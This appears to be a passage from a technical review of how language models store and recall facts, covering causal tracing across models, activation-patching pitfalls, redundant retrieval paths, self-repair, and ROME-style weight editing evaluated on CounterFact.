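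The additive account also includes an enriched subject and a late role for attention, but it gives the relation a different role. Geva and colleagues hold that the relation determines what attention takes from the subject, while Chughtai and colleagues hold that much of the relation's influence is a separate contribution that would be nearly the same for any subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads with activations from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. Both accounts can be partly right, since the relation sometimes also affects how strongly a subject head attends to the subject's name.

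Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final scores, so it misses any influence that passes through later layers.

### Where the peaks lie in newer models

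The early site is not at a fixed depth. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, traced three newer models, each in a base version and a version with further training to follow instructions. They used tracing to choose layers for editing. The layer with the strongest effect at the last subject token was:

| Model | Number of layers | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
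| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 | 14 |

The Llama peak is about an eighth of the way through the model, while the GPT-2 XL peak is about a third of the way through. But Kwon and colleagues had only 41 to 62 usable prompts per model, and some of the peaks are only slightly higher than the effects at other layers. In the base version of Llama, restoring layer 4 recovered 28.3% of the total effect, compared with 28.2% for layer 3 and 21.6% for layer 10. The shift from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3 may also be smaller than it looks, because both layers have strong effects in both versions.

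Qwen3 had much larger effects than the others. In its instruction-tuned version, restoring layer 14 recovered 111% of the total effect on average. A figure above 100% means the right answer became more likely than in the clean run, which is possible because the rest of the prompt is still processed differently in the two runs.

### Early attention in Qwen models

The balance between MLP layers and attention may vary too. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could recall. The DeepSeek models were distillations, smaller Qwen or LLaMA models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 model.

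In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring MLP outputs in early layers had the familiar strong effect at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, both with 28 layers, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, mostly in one layer near the start. Choe and colleagues then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were plausible attributes of the subject. Removing early attention outputs substantially reduced that count in the two Qwen-based models.

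Freezing gave a different result. They restored a hidden state and froze the layers where the effects were most concentrated, as in the test by Meng and colleagues, and measured how much of the state's effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

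On the freezing test, the Qwen-based models look much like LLaMA. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing understates the role of attention because information can bypass a frozen layer. They put more trust in the experiment that removes outputs, and conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers.

Another explanation is that early attention builds the key by collecting the earlier parts of the name at the last subject token. Without them, an MLP layer cannot recognise the subject. Restoring attention outputs would then repair the name, removing them would break it, and freezing them after the experimenter has restored a clean state would have little effect, even if attention stored no facts. One control suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration with 100 single-token subjects, which have no earlier parts to collect,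 and the Qwen-based models still depended more on early attention than the GPT models did.

Reliance on early attention does not follow model family exactly either. Early attention also contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and removing it caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The DeepSeek distillation based on a LLaMA model showed no clear contribution from attention, so the pattern seems to come from the base model. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these alone separated the models that rely on early attention from the others.

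In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B and found that the early site was mainly in the MLP layers, with early attention contributing less, which weakens the contrast further. Together, the results support a larger role for early attention in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. They do not show that attention has replaced the MLP layers, since freezing the MLP layers removed most of the effect even in the models where attention looked strongest.

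### Models that read in both directions

Ordinary language models may retrieve many attributes at the last token of a name because that position has no access to the words after it. Masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words, can be used to test this explanation because every position has access to every other. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, the position of "le", the last token of the name, has access to "is in downtown".

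Park and Jo traced two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by adding eight masked tokens after the prompt and measuring the right answer's probability at the first one. They again found an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token and a late site, dominated by attention, where the model produces its answer. LLaDA is more informative because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the pattern. The one-way flow of information therefore can't be the only reason models look up facts at the end of a name.

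The early site was weaker in both models. Since facts that a model is confident about tend to produce stronger effects, Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. At each level of confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as Llama-3-8B's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen2.5-7B's. They infer that masked diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The peaks may also be lower because two-way attention spreads the noise more widely, so that repairing one state undoes less of the damage.

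Two other methods support the location found by causal tracing. Park and Jo also removed MLP outputs at the last subject token and, separately, used gradients to estimate how much each output affected the answer. The layer profiles from both methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the tracing results. But all three methods used a single pass through the model, and these models normally generate text over many passes.

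### Noise or another name

The size of the early peak can depend on how the experimenter damages the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly stood out with swapped names. Across different window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

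Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data and disrupts its normal mechanisms. Their evidence is tentative and comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but this behaviour largely disappeared under noise.

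Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the type of noise. They tried noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings, uniform noise, and noise that also covered the token after the subject. The early site remained each time, although the effects were smaller. These checks suggest that the site was not created by one particular kind of noise, but they did not test swapped names.

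Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names, but they do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. The two methods also measure different things. Noise removes nearly all of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, while swapping in the Colosseum keeps what the two have in common, including that each is a famous landmark in a European capital. Restoring a state after a swap can therefore reveal only what distinguishes the two. A lower peak after swapping may mean that the middle MLP layers contribute a good deal of information that is not specific to the city.

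### Several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers also produces a sharper peak than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Windows are useful because restoring a single MLP output has almost no measurable effect. If ten layers each contribute a little, testing them one by one could miss the lookup.

Probabilities exaggerate the gap between the effect of restoring several layers together and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and each of ten layers doubles its odds. Restoring one layer raises the probability to about 2%, so the ten separate effects add up to roughly 10 points. Restoring all ten multiplies the odds by 1,024 and raises the probability to about 91%. Zhang and Nanda recommend instead measuring the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. In this example,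 each layer adds the same amount to that difference, so the joint effect equals the sum.

A peak measured over a window of layers is also weak evidence about any single layer. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest MLP window is around layer 17 and covers layers 13 to 22, more than a fifth of the model's layers.

### Patching one direction

Some researchers replace only part of a vector, hoping to find the exact direction that encodes a fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a replacement can produce the expected answer through a route the model does not normally use.

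Suppose, for example, that a layer has two activations, x and y. x is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but the output matrix gives x zero weight. y is 0 for both landmarks, but the model would answer "Paris" if y were 1. Replacing the Colosseum's whole vector, (−1, 0), with the Eiffel Tower's, (1, 0), does not change the layer's output, which correctly indicates that this layer does not help the model tell the two landmarks apart.

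Now suppose someone patches only the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors' projections onto v differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1) to the Colosseum's vector. The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch turns the difference in x, which has no effect on the answer, into a change in y, which never differs between the prompts.

MLP activations have many directions that make this possible. In GPT-2 XL, W_out turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a case in the task with John and Mary. Patching one direction in an MLP layer appeared to control which name the model chose, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also argue that edits to a single MLP layer can work through such dormant routes.

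Makelov and colleagues find it implausible as a general explanation that the direction is real and a second one normally cancels it, though they accept that this is possible in principle. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both distinguish the landmarks, and their effects on y add up to zero. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

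The illusion does not directly affect causal tracing, which replaces whole vectors. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching single directions, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than MLP activations. In the same task, they found a residual stream direction that encodes the positions of the names. They confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's internal steps, in addition to the change in its answer.

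## Facts spread over several layers, with spare routes

Restoring one hidden state at the end of a name can bring back an answer, but many earlier layers may have contributed to that state. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tried to count those layers. They removed layers from the processing of the name, one jump at a time, until the model could no longer give the answer.

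### The layers one answer needs

Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The first operation, lock, takes the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies them unchanged into every later layer at the same positions. Later layers still process the rest of the prompt. If the lock comes too early, the model continues with something like "The". Processing of the name is complete for this fact at the earliest layer where the locked model still answers "German", which here is layer 9, counting from 0.

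The second operation, isolate, tests which layers up to that point the answer depends on. It uses another prompt of the same form with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is":

1. Choose a set of layers, the candidate path.
2. Feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" into the first layer on the path, and feed each path layer's output into the next path layer.
3. In the layers between them, replace the name's hidden states with those from the Bill Gates run.
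4. Check whether the model still answers "German" rather than "English".

Without the third step, attention could still pick up facts about Merkel from the skipped layers and carry them to the final position.

At each step, the greedy search skips as many layers as it can. Feeding the embedding straight into layer 5 gives the wrong answer, "English", but feeding it into layer 4 works. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest output gives the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path because dropping any layer from it should make the answer wrong. A shorter path through other layers may exist.

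They ran the search on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. They then repeated it without requiring the path to end where the first one did, which allowed it to use deeper layers. The averages were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the attribute is complete | 4.61 | 7.97 |
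| Steps in the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The depths in the first row are close to layers 4 and 8, where Kwon and colleagues found the strongest tracing effects in the base versions of the same two models. The depth varies a lot between individual facts, and a few are complete only at layer 15 or even 20.

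"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama. Two-thirds of Llama's primary paths use every layer up to the end point, and the average path skips 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are spread over the weights of several layers, but the path lengths don't show this directly.

By their own account, a path layer can extract the attribute from the weights, prepare the name's representation for that extraction, or convert the result into a form the rest of the model can use. A path of five layers could therefore consist of four that prepare the representation of "Angela Merkel" and one that stores her mother tongue.

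They looked for a separate recognition stage by inserting hidden states from along the path into a prompt designed to make the model spell out the name that a state represents. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. So the model may not need to identify Merkel explicitly before it retrieves facts about her, although failing to decode a name is weak evidence that the state doesn't represent it.

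### Whether the finished state is enough

Hochman and colleagues also tested the hidden state at the end of each path. The percentages below are failure rates, the share of prompts on which the model no longer gave the right answer:

| Intervention | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the finished state with the other subject's | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
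| Keep the finished state in later layers only | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Put it in the path layers and all later layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Put it in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The near-total failure in the first row means the model almost always needs the finished state. In the second row, Llama still answers 55.5% of prompts correctly, even though every earlier layer holds information about the wrong subject. For the other 44.5%, the finished state alone is not enough.

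One reason is that attention also moves information from the name to later words in earlier layers. In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one path layer had to pass information about the subject to later positions through attention. About 15% of all paths needed this at layer 0, before the model could plausibly have retrieved the attribute, so attention may be carrying the name itself to a later word, where other layers look up the fact. This complicates the three-step account, in which attention collects an attribute the model has already retrieved. But some failures may be side effects of the intervention, since the last row places a finished state in layers that normally receive a much less processed one.

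### What the alternative paths mean

The alternative paths skip far more layers than the primary paths, 6.46 on average in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts in each model, combining the first part of the primary path with the last part of the alternative path also gave the right answer. There are probably more routes than these, since the greedy search misses many combinations.

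The depth of these routes depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest state from the path instead of states from the Bill Gates run, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later, at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. The primary paths and the lengths of the alternative paths hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suspect that the conflicting information about Gates forces the model to compute the attribute earlier.

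They also caution that the model may never normally use the deep routes, which could be leftovers from training. To find one, the experimenter withholds the subject's embedding and then feeds it to a layer that would normally receive a heavily processed version of the name. If that layer can still help produce "German", its weights have an ability that the model may not need in a normal run. That ability could still matter after an edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits may work at layers other than those identified by tracing because several transformations are needed.

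### Many neurons with related meanings

A deep layer can take over from an early one only if the two represent information in similar enough ways. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found evidence of such similarity in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. When they moved a single neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to interpret a neuron's output. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. It varies by text position, so the lens averages it over many positions to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying a neuron's column of W_out by that matrix and then applying the model's readout gives the words the neuron tends to promote.

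The average is only an approximation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved J++ lens groups each layer's hidden states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

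A neuron's output can explain why it responds to inputs that look unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of 32 responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the evangelist's name and the first word of the tool's name, "John the Ripper". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

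They also switched neurons off to see when the model would get a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, which fits the limited effect Dai and colleagues saw from silencing their "knowledge neurons". The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore call facts distributed but still readable, because no small group of neurons holds the whole fact, but someone can inspect each neuron's contribution and see how it relates to the fact.

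Other recent work supports the idea that neurons can be interpreted, though it isn't specifically about facts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had another model use them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.

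A fact may survive the loss of several neurons because many others contribute to it independently, or because the rest of the model compensates for the loss.

### When later layers compensate

Researchers call this response self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance at the final position in two ways. First, they applied the readout to the layer's output to get its direct contribution to the top answer's score. Second, they replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts and measured how much the score dropped.

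For most prompts and layers, disabling a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, because later layers also lose the disabled layer's output. In the reported examples, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which normally pushed the top answer's score down, did so less after the loss. On average, these changes made up for only part of the loss.

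In the task with John and Mary, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing three attention heads changes the score difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. The paper proposes measuring each component's importance twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. A backup head has little effect in the first test and a large effect in the second, so testing heads one at a time in the intact model would miss it.

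### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when a component is disabled, most of the compensation comes from components that were already counteracting it, not from backups that switch on. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to the score for "Seattle", and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The neuron appears to make up the other 2 points, but the rule it follows hasn't changed.

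Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on models that judge whether a factual statement is true. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons whose signal accounted for 53–57% of the model's total preference for the right verdict. They weakened this signal in steps until it was reversed, and measured how other neurons and directions responded. A component that switches on should stay flat until the loss passes some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change.

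They found that the responses were mostly linear. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope. Of those, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two new strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The strength of a component's response also correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the main neurons' output. The 52-to-16 split may not hold for neurons in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Their task also tests judgement of a stated fact, which may differ from recalling it.

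In the John and Mary task, seven of the ten testable heads fit the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that not all repair works this way. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one after another gradually reduced suppression by other heads until almost none was left, while the backup heads contributed more. In a separate test, hiding the retrieval heads' direct output from selected later heads reproduced the drop in suppression but not the increase in the backup heads' contribution. The backup heads must therefore also depend on other changes that the full removal causes.

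Layers also offset one another when a model runs normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions are the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where most factual lookup seems to happen.

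When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. A layer's output would then be a poor guide to what the model keeps. They found no such pattern in the GPT-2 family, the source of much of the early evidence that layers add information about a subject step by step.

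### Removing or compressing deep layers

Researchers can also delete layers permanently instead of disabling them for one run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers that changed the hidden state little from open models, then repaired the damage with a small amount of training. Scores on question-answering benchmarks held up well until the researchers had removed a large share of the layers, up to about half in some models.

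Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth Is in There*, kept all the layers but simplified individual weight matrices through rank reduction, which replaces a matrix with a close approximation that leaves out its weakest independent directions. GPT-J answered more CounterFact questions correctly after matrices in its late MLP layers were simplified this way. The dropped parts tended to favour common words or wrong answers of the right type, so some of the late weights had been keeping the model from giving facts it could otherwise recall.

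*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines how much each layer contributes in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Layers in the second half added much less relative to the existing residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping one affected later computation and the prediction less.

If a model still answers a question correctly after losing a layer, that layer's weights were not its only source for the answer. The deleted layer may still have held a full or partial copy that the model didn't need, which the alternative paths in Llama and Qwen make plausible. Many benchmarks are also easier than free recall because they offer a choice of answers, and a model may pick "Seattle" from a list when it can no longer produce it unaided. Training after the deletion further complicates the result, because it can make the remaining layers better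 at using what they already store.

A lost answer is also hard to interpret. The missing layer may have converted the answer into a usable form without storing it, which is the third job that Hochman and colleagues describe. Cheng and colleagues found that a model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for training models to forget hazardous material about cybersecurity. Most of these methods similarly seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

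### Rules have a different depth profile

A fact such as Merkel's mother tongue has one short answer, but a rule can take several forms, which the model may process at different depths. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. For the geometric mean of two numbers, these could be √(ab), "the square root of the product of the numbers" and √(4 × 9) = 6.

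They then ran causal tracing on each form. In all four models, the strongest effects were at the last token of the name, as with ordinary facts, but their depth depended on the form:

| Model | Number of layers | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | around 3–5 | around 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | around 7–9 | around 15–16 |

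Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model stores the forms of a rule in different layers. The gap is large and consistent, although the 1,000 prompts per form cover only 200 rules and so include many repeats. But a model can recite the formula for the geometric mean, whereas the instance requires it to apply the formula to 4 and 9. The later peak may therefore come from the calculation, and the model may use the same stored rule in both cases.

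## Writing a new fact into a single layer

Causal tracing swaps hidden states during a run but does not change the weights. To test whether the middle MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues also edited the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites the matrix W_out of one MLP layer so that the model links a subject to a new object. ROME treats W_out as an associative memory, so to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, it needs a key for the Space Needle, a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a way to store this pair with little damage to other pairs.

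### Finding the key and the value

The key, k, is the layer's activation vector at "le", the last subject token. Preceding text affects this vector, so ROME puts short random texts in front of the name and averages the resulting vectors. Without those texts, ROME's overall score on the benchmark described below drops from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME finds the value v by gradient descent. It freezes the weights, replaces the MLP layer's output at the token "le" with an adjustable vector, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. In at most 20 steps, it adjusts the vector to raise the probability of "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". A second loss term penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

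The later layers help determine the value that ROME writes. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18 of 48 and searches for the value by working backward from the answer through all the layers after it. The resulting vector only has to make those layers produce "Paris" on the prompts used in the search, so it may not look like "Paris" in the logit lens.

### Inserting the pair

Let K and V hold the layer's existing keys and values, and let C = KKᵀ. ROME assumes that W already fits these pairs as well as possible in the least-squares sense, which means WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix W′ must return v for k exactly and otherwise keep the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. Adding the exact requirement with a Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so

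W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The requirement W′k = v then fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which measures how much q overlaps with the edited key. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors collected on Wikipedia text. The estimate can be off by a constant factor because that factor cancels out.

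A small example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, and let the first output entry be the score for "Seattle" and the second the score for "Paris". The Space Needle has the key k = (0.8, 0.6), so the layer returns (0.8, 0.6) and "Seattle" scores higher. The edit should make the layer return v = (0, 1) for k. Another Seattle landmark, Pike Place Market, has the key (1, 0), for which the layer currently returns (1, 0).

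If C is also the identity matrix, then Λ = (−0.8, 0.4). The market's key overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so its output becomes (0.36, 0.32), which still favors "Seattle", but only slightly.

If the layer's old keys are nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), then C = diag(9, 1). The overlap shrinks to about 0.09, and although Λ grows to about (−1.86, 0.93), the output for the market is now about (0.84, 0.08). The output for the Space Needle is exactly (0, 1) in both cases. This update changes the common key's output less, but it changes the output for the rare key, (0, 1), more, moving it to about (−1.11, 1.56) instead of (−0.48, 1.24). With the common key counted nine times, the total squared disturbance is 1.9, compared with 4.9 for the update that ignores frequency.

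### Testing the edits on false facts

A false fact is easy to edit into a model that already assigns it a fairly high probability, so Meng and colleagues filled CounterFact with 21,919 false facts that initially have low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its paraphrase prompts include "Gazi University is headquartered in". Its ten neighbourhood prompts are about other organisations in Ankara, such as the airline AnadoluJet, and the edit should not change the model's answers about where they are.

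The rewrite and paraphrase scores are the percentages of prompts on which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The neighbourhood score is the percentage on which it still gives the correct object a higher probability than the new one. The table below compares ROME with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer, a constrained version that limits how far each weight can move, and MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes. The last method in the table edits the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and colleagues.

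| Model and method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
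| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about many neighbouring subjects, while constrained fine-tuning often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both tests. These scores measure how often the model prefers the new object to the old one, but they don't measure by how much. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but by only 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit carries over less fully than the paraphrase score of 96.4 suggests.

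An edit can affect related text that the model generates, but it can also cause errors. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond", combining the new fact with one it already had. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and models edited with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

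### Which word and which layer

Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at different layers of GPT-2 XL, taking the key from different tokens. Edits worked best when the key came from the last subject token. With that key, edits in the middle layers generalised best to paraphrases and affected neighbouring subjects least, with generalisation peaking at layer 18 of 48. Keys from earlier or later tokens produced edits that generalised poorly, affected neighbouring subjects, or both.

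They also tried editing attention at layer 33, near the centre of the late site that causal tracing had found. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they fine-tuned the weights that produce the queries, keys and values of every attention head in that layer, limiting how much each weight could change. Both this edit and ROME made the model complete the original prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME model described it as the symbol of Rome. Given "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the model with edited attention continued with "the Eiffel Tower" and the ROME model with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy".

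We would expect this if late attention helps select the next word and the middle MLP layers supply facts about the subject. But the two edits differ in method as well as location. In GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning of an MLP layer at the very start also generalised badly, with a paraphrase score of only 48.7. Some of the repetition may therefore come from the fine-tuning, not from the layer's depth or the use of attention.

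### Why the last layer cannot take the edit

An edit keyed to the subject should fail in the last layer, because no attention remains to carry W_out's output from "le" to "downtown". The edit could still affect the answer without attention, because W_out also acts at "downtown". If the key there is q, the edit changes the output by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀq. This change is large only if q overlaps with the Space Needle's key, and ROME's update is designed to keep such overlaps small.

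The edit fails even earlier, during the search for v. In this search, ROME changes the layer's output only at "le". If the layer is the last one and the prompt doesn't end with the subject's name, this change has no effect on the probability of "Paris", so the gradient is zero and the search cannot improve v.

This would explain why Hase and colleagues, who also used ROME, succeeded in editing GPT-J at every layer they tested except the last, layer 28. Their rewrite score averaged above 96% at the other layers. This score is the gain in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible gain. Layer 25, the latest layer where the edits succeeded, still leaves three attention layers to carry the value to the final position, which is evidently enough when the search can adapt the value to those layers.

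### Scores at other depths

Success on the edited prompt is a poor guide to which layer is best, because edits at most layers score close to the maximum. The paraphrase score varies more with depth. In the GPT-J experiments, the choice of layer accounted for 28% of the variation in ROME's paraphrase scores but only 1% of the variation in its neighbourhood scores. Part of the 28% must come from layer 28, where the edit fails whenever more text follows the name.

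Hase and colleagues also measured how much an edit disturbs a model's other information about the subject. Before each edit, they used GPT-J to generate five short texts beginning with the subject's name and "is a". They then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to those texts. Editing later layers generally caused less disturbance, the opposite of the trend on most other scores. One possible reason is that an early edit passes through more layers, which can extend the new fact to related claims about the subject.

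In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tried 1,000 CounterFact edits, one fact at a time, at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Layer 1, the second from the input, had the best overall score. At that layer, ROME scored 100 on the edited prompts, 98.1 on paraphrases and 85.7 on neighbours. Layer 1 was also best in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had recommended layer 5. The middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL therefore does not hold for every model, even with the same editing method.

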